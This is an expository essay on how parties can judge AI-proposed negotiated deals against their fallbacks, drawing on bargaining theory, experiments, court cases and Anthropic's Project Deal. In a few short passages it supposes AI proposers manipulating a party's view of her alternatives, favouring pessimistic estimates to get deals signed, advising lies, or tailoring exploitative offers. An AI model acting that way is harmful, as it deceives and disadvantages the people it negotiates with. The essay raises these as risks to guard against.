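On Inspire, about one pair in eight improved its deal, whereas 87% of pairs adopted a proposal from GPT-4.1. But most of the Inspire pairs never entered the post-settlement phase, and of those who did, 40% improved their deal. *Countering Negotiation Power Asymmetries by Using the Adjusted Winner Algorithm* (Zulauf and Wagner, 2023) also reports that negotiators are often reluctant to enter this phase. In the web-domain experiment, the interview was part of the paid task, so nobody had to decide whether reopening a finished deal was worth the trouble. If people had to seek out an AI system themselves, the share who adopted its proposal might be much lower than 87%.

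The older systems also had defects. They calculated improvements from preferences that people had stated before negotiating, and Rangaswamy and Shell's participants found the suggestions unattractive because their preferences had since changed. Inspire did not let people revise their stated preferences. To use a suggestion, a pair had to resume the haggling they thought they had finished. Only about half of the pairs who entered Inspire's post-settlement phase exchanged two or more messages. After people had signed, GPT-4.1 asked them what they wanted and wrote the new agreement itself, so they only had to answer yes or no.

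Rangaswamy and Shell's system was much more useful before people signed. In a simulated sale, 29 of the 68 pairs who used it reached a deal that made good trades across issues, compared with 4 of the 34 who negotiated face to face or by email. This gives Ana and Bruno a reason to bring in a proposer early, even if they also want it to review the deal later.

Zulauf and Wagner measured whether the parties' scores rose, which the web-domain experiment could not do. Their participants played a chocolate manufacturer and a large retailer negotiating eight issues with four options each, which allowed 65,536 possible agreements. An algorithm started from each finished deal and looked for options to swap. Scores rose substantially, and the side with more power tended to gain more. But the study assumed that people accept a replacement whenever it benefits both parties. None of these experiments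 both observed real negotiators accepting an AI's proposal and measured what they gained from it.

### Mediator.ai and the Nash product

Some proposers now try to calculate a balanced deal. Mediator.ai interviews each side, then searches for an agreement both are likely to accept. According to earlyterms' *mediator ai*, Ian Clarke, the founder of the Freenet network, launched it on April 20, 2026. In *Show HN*, posted under the username sanity, Clarke writes that he and his fiancée had hired a mediator for their prenuptial agreement. They found the meetings useful, but he felt the process lacked a systematic way to turn the discussions into a final text. He then came across the mathematician John Nash's 1950 bargaining solution.

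Nash's solution picks the deal d with the highest value of

(u_A(d) − f_A) × (u_B(d) − f_B)

among the deals that leave both parties above their fallbacks. This is the Nash product, and each bracket is one party's margin. If a draft leaves Ana 22 above her fallback and Bruno 10 above his, the product is 220. Margins of 16 and 16 would give 256, so the search would prefer that draft. Margins of 40 and 5 would give only 200, even though they add up to more.

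The formula requires each party's score for every draft, and Clarke notes that even experts struggle to score a complicated deal. He found that language models are also poor at scoring but good at judging which of two drafts a person would prefer. Mediator.ai therefore has a model make many comparisons and estimates the scores from them. It then runs a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of drafts, discards the low-scoring ones, and combines and alters the rest to make new drafts.

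The Bradley–Terry model is a common way to turn comparisons into scores. It assigns scores so that the gap between two drafts matches how often one beats the other. A gap of zero means even odds, and a large gap means that one draft nearly always wins. But a draft that pays Ana one extra dollar, with everything else the same, should win every comparison and so score much higher, although it is worth only a dollar more to her. The gap reflects how reliably the model can identify the draft she prefers, while the Nash product requires a measure of how much she prefers it. The search may therefore settle on an unbalanced deal, and any mistakes from the interviews also affect the search.

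One commenter on Clarke's post expected the most demanding person to do best. Another replied that the formula prevents this, which is partly right. If Ana says that everything matters ten times as much to her, all her margins grow tenfold, and so does every product, so the same draft wins. But she can gain by overstating her fallback. Suppose two people are dividing 100 dollars and would each get nothing without a deal. Splitting the money equally gives the highest Nash product. If one of them convinces the system that her fallback is worth 20 dollars, she gets 60. If both claim fallbacks worth 60, no division satisfies them both and they lose the deal.

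Clarke's demonstration case also shows how much a party's decision depends on what happens if they refuse. Maya and Daniel run a bakery. Daniel wants to keep their original equal split, Maya wants 70% of the equity, and the system proposes 60/40 in her favour, with a way for Daniel to earn back an equal share. Several commenters thought this was a poor result for him. It very probably is if he would keep half of a working business by refusing. But the deal could still pass his check if Maya would otherwise leave and the bakery would close.

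### Why some worthwhile deals fail

A buyer with a private maximum price and a seller with a private minimum have to find out whether a deal is possible and, if so, at what price (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026). A proposer that asks each of them for a price uses the same answers to settle both questions. This is the difficulty behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem that some worthwhile trades must fail without a subsidy.

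Suppose the seller's minimum price is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and so is the buyer's maximum. The proposer asks for both numbers and, if the buyer's is higher, proposes the midpoint as the price. A seller who would accept 40 has a reason to name a higher figure, since half of any exaggeration is added to the price. The buyer has the same reason to go lower. Chatterjee and Samuelson worked out in 1983 how far each would go if both understood the situation. The seller names 25 plus two-thirds of the true minimum, and the buyer names about 8 plus two-thirds of the true maximum. A seller who would accept 40 therefore asks for about 52, and a buyer who would pay 60 offers about 48. The proposer finds no possible deal, so the two miss a trade that would have gained them 20 in total.

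When both exaggerate like this, they trade only if the buyer's maximum exceeds the seller's minimum by at least 25. This happens 28% of the time, although a trade would be worthwhile in 50% of cases. The lost trades are the less valuable ones, so they still capture 84% of the available gain on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no other rules would do better in this example.

Removing both parties' incentive to lie requires outside money. For the buyer to have no reason to lie, the price she pays must not depend on the number she gives, and the same goes for what the seller receives. One way to arrange this is for the buyer to pay the seller's 40 and the seller to receive the buyer's 60. Neither then gains by lying, and every worthwhile trade goes ahead, but a third party has to supply the missing 20. The theorem shows that no better-designed rules would remove this shortfall.

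The theorem still applies to a more capable AI proposer that searches harder, because the proof covers every possible set of rules. But the proposer can help by changing the situation. If both people know that the seller's minimum is never above 40 and the buyer's maximum is never below 60, a fixed price of 50 always works without anyone revealing anything. Evidence also helps. If Ana shows the proposer her outside buyer's written offer of 100, she can no longer claim it was 130, but she can still exaggerate the chance that the sale will close.

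### Refusing a good deal to get a better one

A party can also hold back at the last step by refusing a draft that it prefers to its fallback. Suppose Ana thinks that if she refuses, Bruno's side may send a new draft worth 110 to her, and that otherwise she will be left with the outside sale, worth 80. The current draft is worth 102 to her. Accepting it gains her 22 over her fallback, while a new draft would gain her 30, so refusing is better on average if the chance of a new draft is above 73%. If the current draft were worth only 84 to her, a chance of 14% would be enough. So a proposer that gives her the smallest possible margin over her fallback, as one working for Bruno might, also gives her the strongest reason to gamble on refusing.

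Bruno can reason the same way. If each party independently rejects 30% of good drafts for tactical reasons, only 49% of good drafts survive. A rule that the first proposal is final removes this motive, as long as both parties believe it. They could still mislead the proposer in the interviews or call each other after the proposal fails.

The web-domain experiment provides little evidence about tactical refusal, because participants had almost nothing to gain by refusing a draft they liked. They received only one proposal, would probably never meet again, and had been told that they were not competing for the bonus.

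In practice, people may hold out less than the theory predicts because the calculation is hard. The seller in the 0-to-100 example has to know how likely each of the buyer's values is, and how much the buyer will exaggerate, to exaggerate by the right amount. Most people don't know this, and many will say roughly what they want. The difficulty may be less of a deterrent for a party with an AI delegate, which could estimate the odds and recommend a lie in seconds.

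Repeated dealing can also make people more honest. If Bruno often licenses designs and keeps turning down reasonable drafts, designers will stop bringing him their work, and a proposer with a record of his past claims can give the next one less weight. But he may decide that a reputation for stubbornness is worth a few lost deals. Flexible people in Fanning's model hold out for this reason, since they have to give in once the other side knows they are willing to compromise.

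## Estimating what refusal would bring

Ana estimated that her fallback was worth 80 by multiplying one price by one guess. Every decision she has faced so far, including whether to hold out for a better draft, depended on that estimate.

To value its fallback, a party lists what it could do after refusing, works out what each option would bring on average, subtracts the costs and any loss from waiting, and takes the best. Suppose Ana has two options besides the outside sale, which is worth 80. She could make the product herself, with a 50% chance of earning 150, but she would first have to spend 30 on tooling, so this option is worth 45. Or she could license the design to a small workshop for a certain 40. The outside sale is the best of the three. She can't add their values together because she can take only one, though a party with several middling options can easily overestimate its fallback.

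A party can combine options if it can try them one after another. If the workshop still wanted the design after the outside sale fell through, Ana's fallback would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. But the workshop and the toolmaker both need an answer now, so a failed sale would leave her with nothing.

The figure of 80 also depends on the outside buyer paying promptly. If the sale took a year, and Ana valued 110 in a year the same as 100 today, her fallback would be worth about 73. She should discount the licence's second payment in the same way, since it also comes later.

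### Two ways to be wrong

If Ana believes the proposer's forecast, the licence is worth 102 to her. It passes her check however likely she thinks her outside buyer is to buy, because even a certain sale would bring only 100. Her estimate of that likelihood matters more for a less generous draft, such as one worth 85.

| Chance that the outside sale closes | Fallback value | Margin on the licence at 102 | Answer to a draft worth 85 |
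|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70 | 32 | Accept |
| 80% | 80 | 22 | Accept |
| 95% | 95 | 7 | Refuse |

Suppose the true chance is 80%. If Ana believes it is 95%, she overrates her fallback, refuses the draft worth 85 and ends up with 80 on average. If she believes it is 70%, she underrates her fallback and would accept a draft worth 75. Either mistake leaves her 5 worse off on average, but she is more likely to notice the first, because she sees whether the buyer pays. If she accepts the draft, the buyer goes elsewhere and she never finds out, so people who habitually underrate their alternatives get little chance to discover the error.

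### How well people predict their alternatives

Lawsuits are a good place to study how people estimate their fallback, because it is usually a trial and both sides are predicting the same verdict. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students the same 27-page file about a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Half played a plaintiff suing for $100,000 and half played the defendant. Each pair had 30 minutes to settle, and simulated legal fees mounted every five minutes. If they didn't settle, they got the ruling of a judge who had read the same file. Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for coming close.

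In the 26 ordinary pairs, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, and nine pairs failed to settle. The other 23 pairs first read that litigants often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list the weaknesses in theirs. The gap between their guesses averaged $4,676, and one pair failed to settle.

If the plaintiff's estimate of the award exceeds the defendant's by enough, no deal will be acceptable to both. Suppose a trial would cost each side $10,000 and both expect an award of $30,000. The plaintiff should accept anything above $20,000, and the defendant should pay anything below $40,000. But if the plaintiff expects $41,000 and the defendant expects $19,000, the plaintiff will hold out for more than $31,000 while the defendant will pay less than $29,000. An AI mediator won't find a settlement by redrafting the proposal, because the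 obstacle is how the two sides value their fallbacks.

Warning people about the bias doesn't seem to be enough. In earlier experiments, Babcock and colleagues found that litigants who heard about it expected to see it in their opponents but not in themselves. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) traces the bias to selective evaluation of the evidence, which would explain why making people write down the contrary evidence works better. The participants were students playing for course grades, and some may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. Still, the exercise takes little effort, so Ana can list the reasons her buyer might withdraw, such as not having the money yet, before settling on 80%.

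Real litigants also refuse many offers that they would have done better to accept. Kiser, Asher and McShane's *Let's Not Make a Deal* (2008, reprinted in the Contra Costa County Bar Association's *A Mediation Skills Workshop*) covers 2,054 California civil cases decided by a judge, jury or arbitrator after settlement talks failed. Kiser and colleagues count a refusal as an error if the party's result was no better than the last offer it had refused. Plaintiffs made this error in 61.2% of cases, at an average cost of $43,100. Defendants made it in only 24.3%, but at an average cost of $1.14 million. Three earlier studies had found similar error rates.

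These figures count bad results, which can follow from good judgement. A plaintiff with a 30% chance of winning $500,000 does better on average by refusing $100,000, but this method would count the refusal as an error 70% of the time. The averages that Kiser and colleagues give for each group of cases imply that plaintiffs overall won about $536,000 per case, compared with last offers of about $112,000. Refusing therefore left plaintiffs better off on average before their own legal fees, probably because of a few very large verdicts. Plaintiffs' last demands averaged about $667,000, so defendants also paid less on average by refusing, though legal fees would have used up some or all of the difference.

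The sample leaves out everyone who settled, so it cannot show how many people accepted too little, and it probably overrepresents overconfident litigants. Money may also not have been the only motive. The mediator Jeff Trueman notes that some lawyers measure success differently and would try the same cases again. But when the law professors Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud interviewed 735 lawyers for one of the earlier studies, only three mentioned a desire for vindication as a reason for going to trial.

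The classroom experiment is the better evidence of misjudgement, because two people who read the same file and make predictions $20,000 apart cannot both be right. The California cases are more useful as a warning about how widely outcomes vary. A defendant who is usually right to refuse can still lose a million dollars when wrong, which is a serious risk for anyone who could not absorb the loss.

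### When the proposer estimates the fallback

A proposer can also influence a party's estimate of its fallback. Suppose an AI system working for Bruno tells Ana, with an impressive analysis of the outside buyer's accounts, that the sale has only a 50% chance of closing. If she believes it, she values her fallback at 50, and an offer of 55 passes her check. If the true chance is still 80%, accepting leaves her 25 worse off on average, even though the licence is clear and accurate. A neutral proposer may have a similar incentive if its owner measures success by the number of signed deals, since pessimistic estimates make both parties more likely to sign.

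In *Game Over* (2024), the legal scholar Horst Eidenmüller predicts that AI will make it harder for negotiators to claim alternatives they don't have, because software can check public information in moments. He also expects large businesses to use AI to improve their own alternatives and worsen the other side's. Ana can check a claim that her buyer is unreliable. But if Bruno persuades the buyer to withdraw, her fallback is worse, and even a perfect check will show that she should accept poorer terms.

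Sometimes the other side controls the fallback from the start. Eidenmüller describes how Walmart began using a chatbot in 2022 to renegotiate some supplier contracts. The chatbot asked for early-payment discounts or more time to pay. In return, Walmart would give up its right to end the contract immediately and without cause, and suppliers would get 30, 60 or 90 days' notice instead. Of the suppliers who took part, 64% reached an agreement. A supplier who refused kept a contract that Walmart could end immediately, and had to guess how Walmart would react to estimate what refusing was worth.

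The most convincing evidence about a fallback is usually a live offer. Ana can ask her buyer to sign one that stays open until after Bruno's deadline, and to put down a deposit. If the buyer would forfeit a deposit of 20 by withdrawing, Ana's fallback rises to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 = 84. A buyer willing to pay a deposit is also probably more likely to close.

If Ana has no live offer, she can pay for an independent valuation, preferably from someone who earns the same whatever she decides and who hasn't seen the proposer's figure. Experience alone may not make an adviser accurate. Kiser and colleagues found that the type of case and the forum affected errors more than lawyers' characteristics, such as experience. Ana should also avoid paying for precision that couldn't change her answer. For a draft worth 85, she only needs to know whether the sale is more or less than 85% likely to close.

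### When a court values the fallback

In English law, a judge sometimes has to value the fallback of creditors who have rejected a deal. A company in financial trouble can propose a restructuring plan under Part 26A of the Companies Act 2006. Creditors vote in classes, and a class agrees if those holding at least 75% of the debt voted say yes. The court can impose the plan on a class that votes no, which lawyers call a cram-down, if at least one class with a real economic stake in what would happen without the plan has agreed, and no member of the dissenting class would be "any worse off" than in the "relevant alternative". The relevant alternative is whatever the court thinks would most likely happen if it refused the plan. The judge therefore compares the plan with the fallback on the dissenters' behalf, and the plan can pass even if it leaves them no better off.

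The company that proposes the plan normally also commissions the valuation. In the Court of Appeal's *Saipem SpA & Ors v Petrofac Limited & Anor* (2025), two companies in Petrofac, an energy services group, had hired the advisory firm Teneo to estimate what creditors would recover if the group went into liquidation. Saipem and Samsung, two of the dissenting creditors, were Petrofac's partners in a refinery project in Thailand. Samsung had a claim of $92.8 million against one of the companies, and Teneo estimated that it would recover 6.9% to 9.3% in a liquidation. Under the plan it would get 10.2%. On their other claims, the two partners would get 1.4% under the plan and nothing in a liquidation.

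But Saipem and Samsung also competed with Petrofac for work. They argued that its liquidation would bring them about $340 million in profits from contracts it would otherwise have won, far more than the plan offered them. The Court of Appeal ruled that these profits did not count. The test compares the value of a creditor's existing rights in the relevant alternative with the value of the rights the plan gives in exchange, and neither company had a right to stop Petrofac from competing. The plans therefore met the condition, even though refusing would have been sensible for the two companies on their own figures. A party that still has its veto, as Ana does, should count everything that would follow from refusal, whether or not a court would.

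The judges nevertheless set the plans aside because Petrofac had not shown that the plans shared the benefits fairly. Investors putting in $350 million, partly as interest-bearing loans, would have received about two-thirds of the restructured company's shares, a stake worth roughly $1 billion on Teneo's lower valuation. Chambers' *Cayman Islands Restructuring Observations Following Petrofac* reports that neither market testing nor expert valuation supported so large a share.

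The idea that a plan must share its benefits fairly goes back to earlier High Court judgments, which the Court of Appeal drew on in *Bondco PLC* (2024), usually called Adler. The court held that meeting the "no worse off" condition is necessary but not sufficient, and that a judge must also ask how a plan divides the value it creates above the relevant alternative. In *Kington S.À.R.L. & Ors v Thames Water Utilities Holdings Limited & Anor* (2025), the same court upheld a temporary rescue plan for a large water company, but rejected the company's argument that creditors who would get nothing in the alternative are, for that reason alone, entitled to no share of the benefits.

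Dissenters can challenge the valuation by bringing their own experts and asking for the material behind the company's figures. Under Adler, the company must hand over that material in good time, subject to confidentiality undertakings, and judges should order disclosure if it doesn't. In practice, dissenters may have little time to use it. The Court of Appeal criticised the rushed timetable in Thames Water and found a "wholesale failure by the parties" to follow Adler's guidance. Clifford Chance's *Court of Appeal explains its reasons for upholding Thames Water plan* (2025) points out that the court's own judgment did not address the valuation arguments. Losing can also be expensive. Mills & Reeve's *Costs judgment in Thames Water restructuring plan appeal* (2025) reports that the company sought about £1.81 million in costs after the appeal failed.

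Dissenters can also argue that the company has chosen the wrong alternative, for example because its creditors would agree to a better plan if this one failed. That is difficult to prove. In a 2025 case involving Waldorf, a North Sea oil and gas producer, the High Court rejected such a proposal as "inchoate", according to the law firm King & Spalding. The judge held that a relevant alternative must be clear and definite, and that an unfinished one doesn't qualify even if it is likely to be achieved. A party making its own decision would do better to include unfinished alternatives, weighted by their chance of success.

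The High Court refused that first Waldorf plan anyway, because the company had not shown that the plan was fair. The UK Supreme Court permitted an appeal and scheduled a hearing for February 2026, but Waldorf withdrew the appeal. Restructuring GlobalView's *Waldorf's Withdrawal* (2025) concludes that Adler, Thames Water and Petrofac therefore remain the definitive authority on fairness.

In May 2026, the High Court approved a second Waldorf plan over the objections of HMRC, the UK tax authority. HMRC would recover 14% of its debt with the plan and 0.1% without it, according to the law firm Myerson's *Re Waldorf Production UK Plc*. HMRC objected that Waldorf's buyer would use about $900 million of Waldorf's tax losses to reduce future tax bills. Solicitors Journal's *Waldorf Production UK Plc* reports that the judge followed Petrofac and excluded future tax from the no-worse-off test, but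 also found that HMRC would be no worse off even if future tax counted. Another creditor, Capricorn, had dropped its objections after a mediation that HMRC declined to join. Howard Kennedy's *Waldorf's second bite at the cherry* calls this the first UK restructuring plan in which the company used mediation to negotiate with dissenters.

### Fallbacks that depend on what others accept

Ana's outside sale doesn't depend on what other designers do, but in some deals each party's fallback depends on how the others answer. A proposer can exploit this. In *Naked Exclusion*, Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (2000) defend a theory they first published in 1991, in which an established seller pays its customers to promise not to buy from anyone else, purely to keep a rival out.

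Duke University's *Exclusive Dealing* (2015), a set of lecture slides, gives an example in which a seller earns 9 from each of three buyers. If a cheaper rival entered the market, every buyer free to use it would gain 12, but the rival can cover its costs only if at least two buyers are free. Compensating all three buyers in full would cost the seller 36, while keeping the rival out earns it only 27, so exclusion looks unprofitable. But the seller could instead offer each buyer just 1 to sign an exclusive contract.

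| What the other two buyers do | A buyer who refuses gets | A buyer who signs gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both sign | 0 | 1 |
| One signs | 12 | 1 |
| Neither signs | 12 | 1 |

A buyer who expects the other two to sign should sign too, because the rival won't enter for a single customer. If all three reason this way, each buyer's check is correct given what the others do, but each gets 1 instead of the 12 they would have had if nobody had signed.

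This outcome depends on very pessimistic expectations. If a buyer thinks each of the other two will independently sign with probability p, her fallback is worth 12 × (1 − p²), and an offer of 1 beats it only if p is above about 96%. She should therefore ask for proof if a proposer tells her everyone else has agreed.

The economists Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston showed in 2000 that the seller doesn't need this pessimism if it can make different offers to different buyers. It could pay two of them slightly more than 12 each and the third nothing. The two gain by signing, the third cannot attract the rival alone, and the seller keeps almost 3 of its 27.

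The seller spends even less by approaching the buyers in turn. If the first one refuses, the seller can still afford to sign the other two for slightly more than 12 each. The first buyer foresees that her refusal won't bring the rival in, so she signs for almost nothing. The second buyer can see that if she refuses, the seller will pay the third slightly more than 12, so she signs for almost nothing too. Once both have signed, the third buyer's refusal is worthless, so all three end up signing for almost nothing even though none of them made a mistake.

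Rasmusen and colleagues accepted the improvement to their analysis but stressed that such contracts work only under limited conditions. One condition is that firms need a minimum scale to operate. If the rival could profitably serve a single buyer, refusing would be worth 12 whatever the other buyers did.

Landeo and Spier (2009), in *Naked Exclusion*, tested the theory in an experiment. When the seller had to make every buyer the same offer, letting the buyers communicate made exclusion less likely and the offers more generous. But when buyers could communicate, letting the seller make different offers made exclusion more likely, and sellers responded to communication with divide-and-conquer offers. An AI proposer that interviews each party privately can easily tailor its offers in this way, so parties to a group deal have good reason to find out what the others were offered.

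A buyer can also sign on the condition that both of the others sign. If they do, she gets 1 instead of nothing. If either refuses, her signature lapses, at least two buyers are free, and she gets 12. As long as the others' answers don't depend on hers, she can't do better by refusing or by signing unconditionally. If all three buyers attach this condition, one refusal frees them all, so each compares 1 with 12 and the seller can no longer exclude the rival at a profit.

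The condition gives every buyer a veto over the whole arrangement. This suits three buyers better than three hundred creditors, some of whom would hold out for more than their share. The Court of Appeal described the cram-down power as a way to stop unjustified vetoes of that kind. A larger group might prefer a threshold. If competition law allowed it, the buyers could promise one another to stay free, and the promises would take effect once two of them had signed, because the rival needs only two customers.

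## Scoring the terms against one's own preferences

Ana's fallback is worth 80, and the payments in the licence are worth 102 to her if the forecast of 70% is right. This comparison is based on the assumption that the other terms have no net value to her. She has to check that herself, because an expert can't tell her how much she cares about, for example, seeing her name on a box.

### Pricing each term

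The usual method is to score each term separately and add up the scores. *Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) sets out the form that many negotiation researchers use:

U(d) = s₁(o₁) + s₂(o₂) + … + s_M(o_M)

Here o₁ is the option that deal d specifies for the first issue, s₁ is the party's private score for that option, and so on for all M issues. The party's BATNA appears as a private threshold on the same scale. Ana could not compare a deal scored in points with a fallback scored in dollars, so it is easiest for her to score everything in money.

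To price a term, she finds the amount of cash she values equally. She would accept 5 less up front to have her name on the packaging, but not 12 less. At 8 she can't decide, so having her name there is worth 8 to her. She prices the rest of the licence the same way.

| Term | Value to Ana |
|---|---|
| Payments, at the proposer's forecast | +102 |
| Her name on the packaging | +8 |
| Finished units for her portfolio | +3 |
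| Ten days of technical help for Bruno's factory | −5 |
| Exclusive rights for Bruno, for three years | −6 |
| Total | 102 |

She can also test the prices by trading terms directly against each other. If the credit is worth 8 and a day of technical help costs her 0.5, she should be willing to give up to 16 days of help for the credit. If she would give only 6, at least one of the two prices is wrong.

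Some systems instead ask a party to spread 100 points over the issues according to their importance. The points have to reflect the gap between the worst and best options actually available on each issue, which people easily forget when asked what is important. Suppose the drafts Ana is choosing between differ by only 2 in payment, while some include the credit and others don't. The credit then makes a difference of 8 and the payment a difference of 2, so credit should get 80 points and payment 20. But Ana would naturally say that payment matters far more than credit, and might give payment 90 points and credit 10.

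### Terms that change each other's value

Adding scores works only if the value of each term stays the same whatever the other terms are. Suppose a new draft offers Ana 5 more up front if the licence runs for ten years instead of three. She once priced a longer licence at −2, but she was thinking of a non-exclusive one, which would leave her free to license the design to others. Her full preferences look like this:

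| | Three years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Non-exclusive | 0 | −2 |
| Exclusive | −6 | −35 |

After three years of exclusivity she could still sell the design elsewhere, but after ten it will probably be out of fashion. Extending an exclusive licence therefore lowers the deal's value to her by 29. The new draft is worth 102 + 5 − 29 = 78, so she should refuse it. If she scored each change separately and added the results, she would get 102 + 5 − 2 = 105 and wrongly prefer the new draft to the old one.

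She could have caught the error by asking whether the value she put on one term would change if another term changed. If so, she should score the two terms together as a single issue with four options. Four terms make only six pairs to check, but ten make 45, and sometimes three terms interact.

People rarely do this work even when a system lets them. Course Match, which Wharton and other business schools have used to assign courses, lets students give each course a value from 0 to 100 and add an adjustment for any pair of courses that are worth more or less together. Eric Budish and Judd Kessler tested it in a laboratory with 25 courses, and *Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) reports that students adjusted an average of 1.08 of the 300 possible pairs. The median student adjusted none, and on average students gave values to only half of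 the courses. About 16% would have preferred a different schedule from the one they got, typically by a margin of 13%. Budish and Kessler still judged students' reports accurate enough for the system to be worth adopting, and students liked it better than the auction it replaced.

The students who made no adjustments may have had additive preferences, but in some settings that is implausible. *Assigning Course Schedules* (2018) covers students choosing tutorials, who cared a great deal about how their classes fitted together in the week. The study tested whether any set of scores for individual courses could reproduce a student's ranking of whole schedules, and no such scores existed for any of the many students it examined. The test was very strict, because each ranking included thousands of schedules and one pair in the wrong order was enough to fail. Ana only needs her scores to put the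 draft and her fallback in the right order.

### Comparing whole packages

She can also skip the scores and ask herself whether she would rather have this licence, with everything in it, or an 80% chance of 100. Her answer will take account of any interactions between terms that she has noticed. But with a long draft she may think only about the two or three terms she remembers, whereas she has to look at every term to add up the scores.

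It therefore makes sense to use both methods and be suspicious if they disagree. If the draft with the ten-year licence scores 105 and Ana still feels reluctant to sign it, she can take out one term at a time until the reluctance goes away, which here would happen when she shortened the licence.

Soumalias and colleagues combine the methods in a similar way. Their system trains a model of a student's preferences on the student's course scores, then corrects the model by repeatedly asking which of two complete schedules the student prefers. In simulations, ten such questions raised the average student's result by 7% to 11%, and the worst-off student's by 17% to 29%. The simulated students made mistakes in their scores at rates taken from Budish and Kessler's experiment. For the gains to carry over, real students would have to find the schedules as easy to compare as the simulation assumes.

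### How much people's preferences move

All of these methods assume that Ana has preferences to report and that they will be much the same next week. Hale and Gratch (2026) provide some evidence on this in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. They had 164 Americans play an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey, with GPT-4o as the customer. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some had an untrained human mediator, and the rest had none. Before starting, each seller spread 100 points over four issues: the refund, the two negative reviews the sides had posted about each other, and the apologies. The sellers stated their preferences again afterwards, and the average rank correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.58. Swapping the first issue in a ranking with the second, and the third with the fourth, gives a correlation of 0.6.

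The cause of the change is unclear. Some sellers may have learned what they cared about during the argument. Others probably had no firm view about an imaginary jersey and would have given different answers an hour later even without a dispute. The payment rule may also have contributed. Sellers earned more for winning the issues they had given the most points, so they had a reason to favour issues they expected to win. They no longer had that reason after the dispute. People with real money at stake may have steadier preferences, although Rangaswamy and Shell's negotiators also found that their preferences had changed by the time a computer suggested improvements.

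The shift affects how to read the study's main results. The AI mediators suggested trade-offs at 38% of their opportunities and the human ones at 7%. When the two sides' priorities differed a lot, sellers with an AI mediator scored more points than those with a human one, and there was weaker evidence that the two sides' combined score was also higher. But Hale and Gratch calculated those points from the sellers' stated preferences, so the score may overstate the gain for a seller who had changed their mind by the end. They also gave both sides zero for walking away, which 47% of pairs with an AI mediator and 58% of pairs with a human one did (a difference that could be due to chance). On that scale no agreement can score lower than walking away, so the experiment can't show whether anyone accepted a deal they should have turned down.

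Ana can measure how much her valuations vary by scoring the terms again a few days later without looking at her first scores. If she values the credit at 5 instead of 8, the licence is worth 99 instead of 102, and her decision stays the same.

### What people noticed in Project Deal

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran a test in which people could compare several sets of results for themselves. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. AI agents then traded for them, each with a budget of 100 dollars. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), published in April, reports that the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in the version of the market whose deals were carried out. The employees met to exchange those goods.

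Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market at the same time. In two of the four, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was more than a tenth of the mean price, which was about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

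The employees didn't seem to notice a difference between the models. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. Anthropic asked them to rank the complete results without telling them which model had acted for them. Seventeen ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily arise by chance.

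With only 28 people, the split is also compatible with a fairly strong preference for Opus, so it doesn't show that Opus and Haiku were equally good. People also had sensible reasons to disagree with the price data, because the agents bought different things in each market. Someone might reasonably prefer a Haiku run in which they overpaid by 3 dollars for a book they really wanted.

A lower price also doesn't mean that a deal fails the check. An employee who got 38 dollars for a broken bike did worse than they would have with a better agent, but their fallback was to keep the bike or try to sell it elsewhere. If that fallback was worth 20 dollars to them, the sale still beat it by 18 dollars.

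Employees couldn't apply the check before a trade, because their agents never asked them for approval. Anthropic says it doesn't recommend using agents this way. In the clearest mistake, an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. He would have caught this immediately. The agent had apparently judged his taste very well, but it missed that a snowboard's value depends on whether the buyer already owns one, just as a ten-year licence's value depends on whether it is exclusive.

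### When a search finds Ana's mistakes

Ana's mistakes do limited damage if they are random and the proposer knows nothing about them. Suppose every deal the proposer can find is truly worth 78 to her, 2 less than her fallback. Her estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 5, so about two-thirds fall within 5 of the true value. If the proposer picks one of these deals at random, Ana will wrongly accept it whenever she overrates it by more than 2, which happens 34% of the time.

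If the proposer has 1,000 such deals and shows her the one that will look best, she will almost certainly accept it. If the errors are independent, that deal will seem to be worth about 94. The figures below for larger searches use the formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, which puts the largest of n normally distributed errors at about (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations.

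| Deals searched | Largest error to expect, in standard deviations | Apparent value of the best-looking deal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 78 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 82 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 94 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.87 | 102 |

A search of a million deals turns up one that looks as good as the licence but that Ana should refuse. A wide margin is much less reassuring if somebody has searched for the deal with the widest apparent margin.

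Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when the individual estimates are unbiased. A decision maker who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed on average. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high and a true value no higher, so its error (the estimate minus the true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero, because its estimate played no part in identifying it. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

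The optimizer's curse is weaker when the options differ in true value, because the top score is then more likely to reflect real value than error. With three options of equal value, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, it falls to 0.54, according to Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which replaced a much lower figure in the original paper.

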